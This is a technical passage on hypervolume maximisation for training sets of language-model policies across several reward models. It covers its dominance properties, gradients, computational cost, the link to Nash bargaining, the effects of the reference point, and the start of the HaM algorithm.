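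A larger hypervolume does not imply a better set, however. B alone covers 0.2025 and the pair {A, C} covers 0.17, although neither set is better than the other in the dominance sense. Another indicator can agree with dominance and still rank these two sets the other way round. *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets* (2026) proposes such an indicator, called magnitude. For two objectives and a reference point at the origin, Emmerich (2026), in *Nonsmooth Set-Gradient Ascent to the Pareto Front*, writes it as

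$$\mathrm{Mag} = 1 + \frac{X + Y}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{HV}}{4},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the highest scores in the set on each objective. B alone has a magnitude of 1.50 and {A, C} has 1.94. Agreement with dominance is a good reason to rule out indicators that lack it, but it does not tell a developer to prefer B to the pair.

The other attraction is that a set must represent the whole Pareto front above $z$ to reach the maximum hypervolume. No set can cover more than the whole front does, because every attainable vector lies inside the region that the front dominates. If the number of attainable vectors is finite, a set that reaches this maximum must include every front point that exceeds $z$ on all objectives, since leaving one out would lose the small box just below it. On a continuous front, the set must come arbitrarily close to every such point, which no finite set can do. For example,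 the area under a straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 0.5, and the best five points cover an area of about 0.417.

With a fixed number of points $K$, the guarantee is therefore weaker. As Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2021) note in *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions*, a set that maximises hypervolume contains only Pareto-optimal points. This holds only if the front has at least $K$ points above the reference point, because otherwise a spare point could be anywhere without changing the volume. It also holds only at the global maximum, because a set that training cannot improve by small changes may still be far from the front.

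Guerreiro and colleagues also mention that rescaling or shifting an objective, along with its coordinate of the reference point, does not change how the hypervolume ranks sets. This matters for reward models because their units are arbitrary. If someone multiplies one reward by 10, every set's volume also grows tenfold, whereas in a weighted sum with unchanged weights that reward would count ten times as much. Nonlinear changes of scale, such as taking logarithms, can change the ranking.

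### Diminishing returns

Adding a vector never reduces the hypervolume, so the indicator is monotone. It is also submodular, which means that a vector adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one that contains it:

$$\mathrm{HV}(S \cup \{v\}) - \mathrm{HV}(S) \;\ge\; \mathrm{HV}(T \cup \{v\}) - \mathrm{HV}(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T.$$

The larger set covers everything the smaller one covers, so it leaves no more of the new box uncovered. B adds 0.2025 to the empty set, 0.1575 to {C} and 0.1225 to {A, C}.

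Submodularity helps when a developer has a long list of finished models and wants to keep $K$ of them. Finding the best $K$ is NP-hard with three or more objectives, so nobody expects a fast method that always finds them. The greedy method repeatedly adds the model that increases the hypervolume most. Guerreiro and colleagues report that its selection always has at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible hypervolume. It often does much better. On the straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 1), it first picks (0.5, 0.5) and then, for example, (0.75, 0.25), for a hypervolume of 0.3125. The best pair, at one third and two thirds of the way along the front, has a hypervolume of 0.333.

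Mukherjee and colleagues infer from monotonicity and submodularity that greedy algorithms "such as gradient ascent" should work well on their objective. The 63% guarantee does not support this, because it applies to algorithms that pick whole vectors from a list, taking the best available one at every step. Gradient ascent instead adjusts the parameters of $K$ networks at once, and it may get stuck at a poor solution, depending on how each network's rewards vary with its parameters. It may still work well in practice, but experiments have to show that.

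### The gradient with two objectives

To increase hypervolume by training, a developer needs to know how it responds to small changes in the rewards. With two objectives, this follows from the staircase sum. Let $(p_k, q_k)$ be the rewards of the $k$-th point, and sort the non-dominated points so that $p$ increases and $q$ decreases. Also set $p_0 = z_1$ and $q_{K+1} = z_2$. Then

$$\mathrm{HV} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - p_{k-1})(q_k - z_2).$$

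Increasing $p_k$ widens the point's own strip and narrows the next one by the same amount. Increasing $q_k$ only makes the point's own strip taller. The derivatives are therefore

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{HV}}{\partial p_k} = q_k - q_{k+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{HV}}{\partial q_k} = p_k - p_{k-1}.$$

Both are lengths of edges on the staircase. Moving a point to the right pushes out the vertical edge below it, and the gain in area is the length of that edge times the distance moved. Moving the point up does the same with the horizontal edge to its left. In the example, the edges are:

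| Response | Weight on first reward | Weight on second reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 |

A already does well on the first objective, and improving its second reward by 0.01 adds 0.0045 to the area, compared with 0.001 for the same improvement in its first reward. The outermost edges end at the reference point, so these gains also depend on where that point is.

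*Multi-Objective Learning to Predict Pareto Fronts Using Hypervolume Maximization* (Deist, Grewal and colleagues, 2021) uses such weights to train a set of neural networks. By the chain rule, the gradient for a network's parameters is the sum of its gradients for the individual objectives, each multiplied by its hypervolume weight. Each training step is therefore a step on a weighted sum of the objectives, except that every network has its own weights, which change as the networks are updated.

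A strictly dominated point, one that some other point beats on every objective, gets no such signal. For example, (0.3, 0.3) lies inside B's box, and a small move in any direction leaves it there, so the covered area does not change and both derivatives are zero. The gradient is undefined for a point that ties with its dominator on one objective. For instance, moving (0.45, 0.3) right by a small distance $t$ adds an area of $0.2t$, while moving it left changes nothing.

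This is a practical problem, because a network that falls behind early has no gradient to help it catch up. *Hybrid Algorithm for Multi-Objective Optimization by Greedy Hypervolume Maximization* (2015) reports that dominated points remain fixed and that points with small gradients barely move. To deal with dominated points, Deist and colleagues sort the points into successive fronts. The non-dominated points form the first front, the points that become non-dominated once those are removed form the second, and so on. They maximise the hypervolume of each front separately, so that the later fronts eventually merge with the first. To keep points with small gradients moving, they also rescale each point's weights to a vector of length 1. For example, A's weights of 0.10 and 0.45 become about 0.22 and 0.98.

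Emmerich combines the fronts into one score by adding the hypervolume of the first front, $\varepsilon$ times that of the second, $\varepsilon^2$ times that of the third and so on, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Dominated points then have a gradient, but the score can jump when a point changes fronts. For example, let B and (0.3, 0.44) be the only two points, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The score is $0.2025 + 0.1 \times 0.132 = 0.2157$. If the second point improves to (0.3, 0.46), it joins B on the first front, and the score falls to 0.2055. Unless $\varepsilon$ is very small, an optimiser that follows this score closely could stop improving a point just before it becomes non-dominated.

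### What it costs to compute

Inclusion-exclusion over $K$ policies has $2^K - 1$ terms, which is 31 for five policies and 1,048,575 for twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore describe the computation their objective requires as exponential in the number of policies.

This is a cost of the formula, which other methods avoid. With two objectives, the staircase needs only a sort and $K$ multiplications. With three, a dimension sweep does something similar. It sorts the points by their third reward and cuts the covered region into horizontal slices at those heights. The volume of a slice is its height times the area of its base, and the base is a two-objective staircase that changes little from one slice to the next. An algorithm can therefore update the area instead of computing it again. The table gives running times for some of the exact algorithms that Guerreiro and colleagues review,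 ignoring constant factors:

| Objectives | Algorithm | Time for $K$ points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | HV3D+ | $K \log K$ |
| 4 | HV4D+ | $K^2$ |
| $J \geq 4$ | Chan's algorithm | $K^{J/3}$ times a power of $\log K$ |
| $J$ in general | Fonseca, Paquete and López-Ibáñez | $K^{J-2} \log K$ |

Chan's algorithm has the best known scaling for four or more objectives, but Guerreiro and colleagues found no available implementation in 2020. For seven or more objectives, they recommend algorithms such as WFG (Walking Fish Group), which is fast in practice despite a worse theoretical bound. Lu and colleagues use the algorithm in the table's last row when they train language models.

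The number of objectives is the harder limit. Computing hypervolume is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Friedrich and colleagues explain that no exact algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of objectives unless P = NP. This hardly matters for two or three reward models, and running a language model to obtain the rewards takes far longer than computing the hypervolume.

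*Approximating the least hypervolume contributor* (2008) suggests random sampling as a way around the limit. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reference point is at zero, hypervolume is the fraction of the unit cube that the boxes cover. We can estimate it by drawing random points from the cube and calculating the fraction that fall inside at least one box. With 10,000 points, we would expect about 2,925 to fall inside the boxes of A, B and C, and the estimated area would have a standard error of about 0.005.

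### Hypervolume as an average over weights

Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, found another way to sample, which also connects hypervolume with weights. They start from Tchebycheff scalarisation, which judges a reward vector by its worst weighted score instead of the sum. In the form they use, the score is $\min_j \lambda_j (v_j - z_j)$, where the $\lambda_j$ are weights. (The form that Qiu and colleagues prefer uses shortfalls from the best scores instead.) Their own version divides by the weights and raises the result to the power $J$:

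$$s_\lambda(v) = \min_j \left(\frac{\max(0,\, v_j - z_j)}{\lambda_j}\right)^{J}.$$

They draw $\lambda$ uniformly from the vectors of length 1 with no negative coordinates, and prove that

$$\mathrm{HV}(v_1,\dots,v_K) = c_J\; \mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\max_k s_\lambda(v_k)\Big], \qquad c_J = \frac{\pi^{J/2}}{2^J\, \Gamma(J/2+1)}.$$

The constant $c_J$ depends only on the number of objectives. With two objectives it is $\pi/4$. ($\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.)

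The proof measures the region in polar coordinates. A ray from the reference point in direction $\lambda$ leaves the box of $v$ at the first side it meets, at a distance of $\min_j (v_j - z_j)/\lambda_j$. All boxes share the reference point as a corner, so the ray leaves their union when it leaves the last box, at the largest of these distances. In two dimensions, a thin wedge around the ray has an area proportional to the square of that distance. In $J$ dimensions, its volume is proportional to the $J$-th power. Averaging this power over all directions and multiplying by $c_J$ gives the whole volume.

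For instance, the diagonal ray leaves the boxes of A and C at a distance of 0.14 and B's box at 0.64, so B has the highest score. B also scores highest in every other direction between about 12.5° and 77.5° from the first axis, a range that covers 72% of the directions. If the average used weighted sums instead, B would never have the best score, so adding B to {A, C} would not change the average.

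The order of the maximum and the average matters. For a single vector, $c_J$ times the average of $s_\lambda$ is the volume of that vector's box, so choosing the one vector with the highest average would select B, whose box has volume 0.2025. Taking the maximum in each direction before averaging lets different vectors count in different directions, and gives 0.2925. A set with a high hypervolume therefore has to contain a good vector for each of many weightings.

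The identity also shows that hypervolume maximisation uses weights, even though the developer does not have to state any. The indicator contains a fixed distribution of them, uniform over directions from the reference point. A developer who cares mostly about harmlessness might well want a different distribution.

Zhang and Golovin use the identity to turn any single-objective optimiser into a multi-objective one. They draw a random $\lambda$, maximise $s_\lambda$, then repeat with new draws and keep all the results. They tested this on pairs of standard test functions with up to 24 variables. Their scalarisation did slightly better than random weighted sums overall, but the difference was hard to see when the front was almost convex. This fits the earlier result that weighted sums can reach every point of a convex front. The tests used synthetic functions and only two objectives, so the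 size of the advantage is weak evidence about language models.

The identity also gives an estimate of hypervolume that avoids the $2^K - 1$ terms. One draws $N$ random directions, finds the best score in each, and averages the results. The work for each direction is proportional to $JK$. Mukherjee and colleagues propose this for large numbers of policies and, citing Zhang and Golovin, put the error at about $\sqrt{2^J/N}$, which implies that each added objective doubles the number of directions needed for a given error. The bound in the cited lemma is worse when there are many objectives, because the number of directions at least triples with each added objective once the average is converted into a volume. With two or three objectives, an exact sweep takes less computation and has no sampling error, even for twenty policies.

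## Which trade-offs hypervolume maximisation selects

A developer who maximises hypervolume never has to write down weights, but the objective still favours some trade-offs over others. This is easiest to see when the set contains a single policy, because its hypervolume is then the volume of one box. Let $g_j = r_j - z_j$ be the policy's gain on objective $j$, meaning how far its average reward lies above the reference point. If every gain is positive,

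$$\mathrm{HV} = g_1\, g_2 \cdots g_J.$$

### Nash's bargaining product

Economists have used the same product since 1950, when John Nash proposed maximising it as a solution to bargaining problems. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes two parties who choose from a set of possible payoff pairs and receive the payoffs at a disagreement point if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the pair with the largest product of gains over that point. If objectives replace the parties and the reference point replaces the disagreement point, this product is the hypervolume of one policy.

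Nash proved that only this solution meets four conditions. The choice must be Pareto-optimal, it must not depend on the units of the payoffs, and it must not change when unchosen options are removed. It must also treat the parties alike, so that swapping their payoffs swaps the result. This last condition makes sense for two people of equal standing, but a developer may have good reasons to treat helpfulness and harmlessness differently.

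Differentiating the product gives $\partial\,\mathrm{HV}/\partial r_j = \mathrm{HV}/g_j$. A small training step therefore follows the gradient of a weighted sum whose weights are proportional to $1/g_j$. These weights are the one-policy case of the edge lengths in the previous section. The objective with the smallest gain gets the largest weight. For example, if a policy's gains are 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the weights are 20% and 80%. However, raising any gain by 1% raises the volume by 1%, so all objectives count equally in percentage terms.

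The logarithm of the volume is $\sum_j \log g_j$, which is a concave function of the rewards. On a convex set of attainable reward vectors it has exactly one maximum, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes for Nash's solution. Call the maximum $r^*$ and its gains $g^*$. A small move from $r^*$ towards any other attainable vector $r$ changes the logarithm at a rate of

$$\sum_j \frac{r_j - r_j^*}{g_j^*},$$

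and this cannot be positive, or $r^*$ would not be the maximum. So $r^*$ also maximises the weighted sum with weights $1/g_j^*$, and a developer who already knew those weights could have found it that way.

Hypervolume breaks some ties that a weighted sum leaves. On the segment between (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), an equally weighted sum scores every point the same. The hypervolume of a single point, which is the product of its gains over the reference point (0, 0), is highest at (0.5, 0.5). If training drifts to (0.6, 0.4), the hypervolume gradient puts 40% of the weight on the first objective and 60% on the second, which pushes the policy back towards (0.5, 0.5).

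Hypervolume maximisation favours the objective that is behind, but it can still leave the gains unequal. Suppose harmlessness can stay at 1 until helpfulness reaches 0.5, and that each further 0.1 of helpfulness lowers harmlessness by 0.2. With the reference point at (0, 0), hypervolume maximisation selects helpfulness 0.5 and harmlessness 1, with a product of 0.5. At that point, helpfulness has twice the weight of harmlessness, but raising it lowers harmlessness by twice as much, so going further does not increase the product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* also describes, gives each objective the same fraction of its best possible gain. It selects about 0.67 for both, with a product of 0.44.

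The choice of objectives also builds in a preference. If a developer adds a second helpfulness reward model that always agrees with the first, the volume changes from $g_1 g_2$ to $g_1^2 g_2$. On the straight front $y = 1 - x$, with $x$ for helpfulness and a zero reference point, the selected trade-off moves from $x = 1/2$ to $x = 2/3$. A weighted sum with equal weights on the three rewards would also count helpfulness twice, but the double counting would be visible in the weights.

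### Moving the reference point

Take the same straight front and a reference point at $(a, b)$. One policy at $(x, 1-x)$ has the volume $(x-a)(1-x-b)$, which is largest when the two gains are equal:

$$x = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}.$$

With the reference point at (0, 0), the choice is (0.5, 0.5). Lowering the helpfulness reference to −1 moves the choice to (0, 1), the policy with the lowest helpfulness on the front. This is because a policy that scores 0 on helpfulness now already has a gain of 1 there, and further improvement counts for less when the gain is large. Conversely, raising the reference point on an objective moves the choice towards that objective.

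Lowering the reference point on every objective at once has a different effect. For a policy with rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, the gradient weights are:

| Reference point | Gains | Weight on first reward | Weight on second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, −10) | 10.8 and 10.2 | 49% | 51% |
| (0, 0) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 20% | 80% |
| (0.19, 0.19) | 0.61 and 0.01 | 2% | 98% |

Miranda and Von Zuben (2016) prove in *Single-Solution Hypervolume Maximization and its use for Improving Generalization of Neural Networks* that the normalised gradient approaches that of the plain average as the reference point moves far away, and that of the worst objective alone as the reference point approaches that objective's value. They also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, treating the error on each training image as a separate objective. Maximising hypervolume led to 20% fewer mistakes on new images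 than minimising the average error. This is one experiment on a small image task, but it shows that moving the reference point can adjust the balance between average and worst-case performance.

With two policies, the reference point also determines how far apart they lie. Put it at $(-R, -R)$ and let the policies have helpfulness $x_1 < x_2$. The staircase sum gives

$$\mathrm{HV} = (x_1 + R)(1 - x_1 + R) + (x_2 - x_1)(1 - x_2 + R).$$

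Setting both derivatives to zero gives $x_2 - 2x_1 = R$ and $2x_2 - x_1 = 1 + R$, so

$$x_1 = \frac{1-R}{3}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{2+R}{3}.$$

With the reference point at (0, 0), the two policies lie one third and two thirds of the way along the front. They move apart as $R$ grows and reach the ends at $R = 1$.

For more policies there is a shortcut. Sliding a point along this front raises one reward exactly as fast as it lowers the other. At the optimum, the two staircase edges next to each point must therefore be equally long, which makes the spacing even. Extend the front in both directions until it meets the levels of the reference point, at $x = -R$ and $x = 1 + R$. The $K$ policies cut this longer line into $K + 1$ equal parts:

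$$x_i = -R + \frac{i\,(1 + 2R)}{K+1}.$$

The formula holds until the outermost policies reach the ends of the real front at $R = 1/(K-1)$. For larger $R$, they stay there and the others spread out evenly between them. *Optimal μ-Distributions for the Hypervolume Indicator for Problems With Linear Bi-Objective Fronts* (Brockhoff, 2010) proves a version of this result for every straight front and every useful reference point, and shows that the best set is always unique. The next table gives the helpfulness of the least helpful policy in the set.

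| $R$ | 1 policy | 2 policies | 5 policies | 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lopsided reference point also matters less as the set grows. With the reference point at (−1, 0), maximising hypervolume places a single policy at $x = 0$, two policies at 0 and 0.5, and ten at even intervals from 0 to 0.9. When only two or three language models are trained, the reference point still strongly affects which trade-offs are selected.

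### Where a large set of policies goes

On a curved front the spacing is no longer even. Auger, Bader and colleagues, in *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization*, worked out where the points go as their number grows. For a front $y = f(x)$, the density of points per unit of $x$ approaches

$$\delta(x) \propto \sqrt{-f'(x)}.$$

This is because the staircase misses a small triangle between each pair of neighbours. If they are $h$ apart in $x$, the front falls by about $|f'|h$ between them, so the triangle has area about $\tfrac{1}{2}|f'|h^2$. With $K\delta$ points per unit of $x$, each gap is $1/(K\delta)$ and the missed area per unit of $x$ is $|f'|/(2K\delta)$. The best density minimises the total missed area, which requires $|f'|/\delta^2$ to be the same everywhere. Otherwise, moving a few points from one stretch to another would reduce the total.

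For example, on the front $y = 1 - x^2$, the share of policies with helpfulness below $x$ approaches $x^{1.5}$. Only 12.5% fall in the first quarter of the helpfulness range, where harmlessness drops from 1 to 0.94. About 35% fall in the last quarter, where it drops from 0.44 to 0. This is a sensible way to distribute a limited number of policies, because neighbouring policies hardly differ in harmlessness where the front is nearly flat.

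The result requires exactly two objectives and a continuous front with a continuous slope. Auger and colleagues also assume that the best sets converge to a continuous density as they grow, with gaps that shrink in proportion to $1/K$. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the density that minimises the limiting error is also the limit of the best finite sets. For a handful of policies, the formula describes a tendency that the reference point can easily outweigh.

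The formula still clears up an old dispute. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether maximising hypervolume selects more points on convex stretches of a front, at its boundary, or at "knees", where the front bends sharply. In the limit, the density of selected points depends only on the slope. Auger and colleagues do find some support for the claim about knees, since the density measured along the curve is highest where the slope is −1. But the location of that point depends on the units, so the concentration at knees is partly a result of how the rewards are scaled. Multiplying the harmlessness reward by 10 moves the point where the slope is −1 but doesn't change which policies are selected, because $\sqrt{-f'}$ grows by the same factor everywhere.

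With three objectives, maximising hypervolume can require uneven spacing even on a straight front. Shang and colleagues give an example in which two objectives always agree and a third conflicts with them. Three evenly spaced solutions are (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0), with the reference point at −0.5 on each objective. Moving the middle one to (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) raises its hypervolume contribution from 0.375 to 0.384. As with the duplicated helpfulness model, maximising hypervolume shifts the set towards the two objectives that agree.

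### When the ends of the front are left out

Auger and colleagues show that on some fronts, the set of policies that maximises hypervolume never includes both the most helpful policy and the most harmless one, wherever the reference point is. An end of the front is left out if a tiny step away from it improves the weaker objective disproportionately more than it worsens the stronger one. Moving the outermost policy inwards from that end then always adds more volume than it removes. The quarter circle $y = \sqrt{1 - x^2}$ is flat at the top and vertical at the right, so hypervolume maximisation leaves out both of its ends.

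Language models trained under a fixed KL budget should have fronts of this kind. Shifting the policy with the highest average helpfulness within the budget slightly towards harmlessness barely reduces its helpfulness, because helpfulness is at a maximum there. Harmlessness, however, rises in proportion to the shift, as long as its scores are not a rescaled copy of the helpfulness scores. An exact optimiser of hypervolume would then never keep the most helpful policy. Little is usually lost by this, because with enough policies the outermost ones come close to the ends of the front. Someone who needs the exact end points can train them separately, with one reward each.

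Auger and colleagues prove that if the front's slope is continuous and neither flat nor vertical at the ends, a large enough set that maximises hypervolume will include both ends for any reference point below the nadir point on every objective. The nadir point combines the worst values that each objective takes on the front. They could not say in general how large the set must be, but for the straight front the condition is $R \ge 1/(K-1)$. A common rule of thumb puts the reference point 1% beyond the range of the objectives, which means $R = 0.01$ here, so the set needs 101 policies to include the ends. With five policies, the outermost ones are each 16% of the way along the front from the nearest end.

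### How well the chosen set covers the front

Users want the set to contain a policy close to their preferred trade-off. Researchers often measure this with a multiplicative ratio. A set has ratio $\alpha$ if, for every point on the front, some policy in the set has rewards that, when multiplied by $\alpha$, are at least as high as that point's on every objective. With a ratio of 1.1, every user can find a policy whose rewards are at most about 9% below those of the policy they wanted.

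Friedrich and colleagues compared the sets that maximise hypervolume with the sets that have the best approximation ratio, requiring both to include the ends of the front. On straight fronts, and on fronts of the form $y = c/x$ running from $(1, c)$ to $(c, 1)$, the two sets are identical. On a quarter circle running from (1, 2) to (2, 1), the twelve points that maximise hypervolume have a ratio of 1.025, while the best possible ratio is 1.021. When they stretched the first objective by a factor of 200, these figures became 1.038 and 1.030. The gap was much larger on stretched fronts that bend inwards, but unrestricted stochastic policies do not produce such fronts.

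When hypervolume maximisation selects a single point, that point can be a poor approximation of the rest of the front. *The Maximum Hypervolume Set Yields Near-optimal Approximation* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2010) describes a family of fronts in which the second reward is 1 at first and then falls as $1/x$. Suppose the first reward runs from 1 to 100 and the fall starts just after 1.01. The corner (1.01, 1) has an area of 1.01, while every later point has an area of exactly 1. Maximising hypervolume therefore selects the corner, although the best available first reward is about 99 times higher. The point (10, 0.1) would be within a factor of 10 of the best value of each reward.

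As the number of points $K$ grows, the worst ratio over all two-objective fronts provably approaches 1 at the best possible rate, with an error proportional to $1/K$. But the proven bound is loose. If both rewards run from 1 to 100, the best sets of 24 points guarantee a ratio of 1.21, while the bound for hypervolume is 2. Few developers will train 24 language models, so the theorem guarantees little for the set sizes they would use.

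Multiplicative ratios are a poor measure for reward models because they depend on where zero lies. A reward of 0.9 is 10% below a reward of 1. Adding five to both reduces the shortfall to under 2%, but people's predicted preference between the two responses stays the same, as does the difference of 0.1. Subtraction is therefore a better way to measure the shortfall for alignment. Bringmann and Friedrich (2010) found that hypervolume maximisation comes within a factor of $K/(K-2)$ of the best possible result on this measure, or 1.2 for $K = 12$ policies, but that the gap can be very large on the multiplicative measure.

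### Units and zero points

Multiplying the helpfulness reward by 10 changes which trade-off a weighted sum favours, but not how hypervolume ranks sets, as long as the reference point is rescaled too. On the quarter circle, equal weights select (0.71, 0.71) before the change and (0.995, 0.10) after it, measured in the old units. Hypervolume with reference point (0, 0) selects (0.71, 0.71) both times.

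Suppose the developer adds 5 to every helpfulness reward, a constant that carries no information. The weighted sum of every policy rises by $5w_1$, so the choice does not change. But hypervolume depends on $r_j - z_j$, so adding 5 to the reward without changing $z$ is the same as lowering the reference point by 5. On the straight front with a reference point of (0, 0), the single chosen policy moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) in the old units, which reduces helpfulness to zero.

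| Change to one reward | Weighted sum, same weights | Hypervolume, same reference point | Hypervolume, reference point changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 10 | Choice can change | Choice can change unless $z_j = 0$ | No change |
| Add 5 | No change | Choice can change | No change |

Nash's theory assumes the property in the last column. *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* states that each party's payoffs can be rescaled and shifted, provided the disagreement point is changed in the same way. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) justifies the rescaling on the grounds that the size of a unit has no meaning of its own. In bargaining, the disagreement point is a real outcome, such as what a worker earns if wage talks fail, so its value changes automatically with the scale. In reward space, someone has to choose the point and adjust it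 whenever the rewards are rescaled or shifted.

This matters because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero. The zero can even differ between prompts, because adding an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ to the reward changes none of the model's predicted preferences.

These amounts cancel in training with a weighted sum, because every response to a prompt gets the same bonus. If a developer computes hypervolume from average rewards, the amounts combine into one unknown shift per objective. If the developer computes it prompt by prompt, the trade-off can vary between prompts for no good reason. For example, suppose the responses to two prompts would each have gains of (1, 1), but the helpfulness model adds 4 on the second. The two objectives get equal gradient weights on the first prompt, but on the second, helpfulness gets 17% and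 the other objective gets 83%.

The remedy is to measure each reward from a reference point that shifts with it. One candidate is the average score of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, because any amount added to all the rewards for that prompt then cancels. This is also the closest counterpart to Nash's disagreement point, since the developer still has the starting policy if training achieves nothing. However, a policy that scores below this reference point on any objective gets zero volume, so the developer may want to set the point somewhat lower.

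A margin is a difference in reward, and preference comparisons determine such differences. With a margin of 2, people would prefer a response with the starting policy's average score to one at the reference point about 88% of the time. Small margins make training concentrate on whichever objective has gained least, and large ones bring it closer to a plain sum of the rewards. A developer could instead set the reference point at the lowest reward in a sample. Adding a constant to an objective's rewards would still have no effect, but one unusually bad response could change the trade-off for the whole set.

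A developer who chooses hypervolume over a weighted sum therefore no longer has to worry that one reward model has a wider range of scores than another, but does have to find a meaningful zero for each.

### Stating the preference openly

A developer who dislikes the built-in preference can change it without giving up hypervolume. Zitzler, Brockhoff and Thiele (2007), in *The Hypervolume Indicator Revisited*, introduced a weighted version. Ordinary hypervolume counts every part of the dominated region equally. The weighted version integrates a weight function $\omega$ over it, so some parts count for more:

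$$\mathrm{HV}_\omega = \int_{\text{dominated region}} \omega(u)\, du.$$

As long as $\omega$ is positive everywhere, the weighted version agrees with dominance for the same reason as the ordinary one.

For one policy, this can express unequal importance. If the reference point is (0, 0) and the weight at each point equals its harmlessness coordinate, the weighted volume of a box is $\tfrac{1}{2} g_1 g_2^2$, and the choice on the straight front moves from $x = 1/2$ to $x = 1/3$. Economists have a matching version of Nash's product. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) reports Ehud Kalai's result that dropping the condition of equal treatment leads to products of the form $\prod_j g_j^{p_j}$, with positive exponents that add up to 1. On the straight front, the chosen policy has $x = p_1$, so the exponents set each objective's share of the available gains. A weighted sum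 would instead jump from one end of the front to the other as its weights pass 50%. The paper also reports that any such product is equivalent to an ordinary Nash problem with more players, much as the duplicated helpfulness model acted like an exponent of 2.

With many policies, the weight function changes how densely they cover each part of the front. Auger and colleagues' formula becomes

$$\delta(x) \propto \sqrt{-f'(x)\; \omega(x, f(x))},$$

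so doubling the density in some region relative to the rest takes four times the weight. With the harmlessness weighting from the example, about 65% of the policies on the straight front would lie in its more harmless half, compared with 50% without weighting. The weights have limits, too. If the exchange rate at an end of the front rules out the end point, no continuous positive weight function brings it back.

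In *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume*, Auger and colleagues observe that hypervolume "inherently introduces a specific preference" and ask how users can supply their own. Doing so gives up part of hypervolume's appeal, because someone must again state a preference before training. The preference is now a weight function over the whole reward space, which is harder to specify than $J$ numbers. It also depends on the reward models' zero points, so if a new version of a reward model shifts its scores, the developer has to move the weight function as well as the reference point. But the weight function puts the preference in a formula that other people can read and dispute, whereas ordinary hypervolume leaves it implicit in the reference point and the list of objectives.

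## Training several policies jointly: the HaM algorithm

Deist and colleagues trained sets of neural networks to maximise hypervolume in 2021, three years before Mukherjee and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They had to decide which hypervolume to maximise. Suppose there are $K$ networks and $n$ training examples, and let $v_k(x_i)$ be the vector of scores that network $k$ gets on example $i$. One option is to average each network's scores over the examples and compute a single hypervolume from the averages. The other is to compute a hypervolume for every example and average those:

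$$\mathrm{HV}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i v_1(x_i), \dots, \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i v_K(x_i)\Big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{HV}\big(v_1(x_i), \dots, v_K(x_i)\big).$$

Deist and colleagues prefer the second, because averages can hide what happens on single examples. In one toy problem, five networks learn two examples whose fronts mostly bend inwards. A network can sit at one extreme of the first front and at the opposite extreme of the second. Its average scores are then balanced although it never produces a balanced output, like the policy that gave half its users advice on evading tax. When the networks maximised the hypervolume of the averages, their outputs covered each example's front unevenly. Maximising the average hypervolume spread the five outputs well over both fronts.

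The second option takes more computation because every example needs its own hypervolume gradient. It also allows the most cautious network on one prompt to be the least cautious on another. This matters little if a person looks at all five outputs and picks one. But a developer who wants to choose one language model for all prompts needs it to make roughly the same trade-off throughout, so the hypervolume of the averages seems the better objective in that case.

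### When hypervolume helped

Deist and colleagues compared their method with fixed weights and with Pareto MTL and EPO, two methods that steer each network towards a trade-off chosen beforehand. In the first experiment, each of five small networks received a number $x$ and predicted both $\cos x$ and $\sin x$ with a single output. The networks minimised two errors, and the reference point was at (20, 20), so the hypervolume could be at most 400. The table shows the median area each method left uncovered over 25 runs. Even the best possible set of networks would leave some area uncovered, because one output cannot match two different targets.

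| The two errors | Fixed weights | Pareto MTL | EPO | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both squared | 0.407 | 2.864 | 0.487 | 0.418 |
| One squared, one absolute | 0.709 | 7.704 | 0.912 | 0.621 |
| Both squared, one divided by 100 | 0.0141 | 1.684 | 0.0115 | 0.0046 |

Fixed weights did slightly better when the two errors were of the same kind, and maximising hypervolume did better when they differed. The other experiments had a similar pattern. When the networks outlined the prostate in medical scans according to two experts who disagreed, the front was symmetric and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. When the networks redrew photographs in the style of paintings, the two losses had very different scales, and maximising hypervolume left about 0.3 of a possible 1,000,000 uncovered, against 9.2 for fixed weights.

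These results suggest that maximising hypervolume is most useful when nobody knows which weights would spread the solutions well. They don't show that it reaches trade-offs that no choice of weights could reach, because better weights might have closed the gap. Rescaling the losses by their size at the start of training was not enough to close it.

### The HaM objective

HaM, the algorithm of Mukherjee and colleagues, starts from a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and responses, and reward models score every response. For each objective $j$, it measures a policy with parameters $\theta$ by a reward-weighted log-likelihood:

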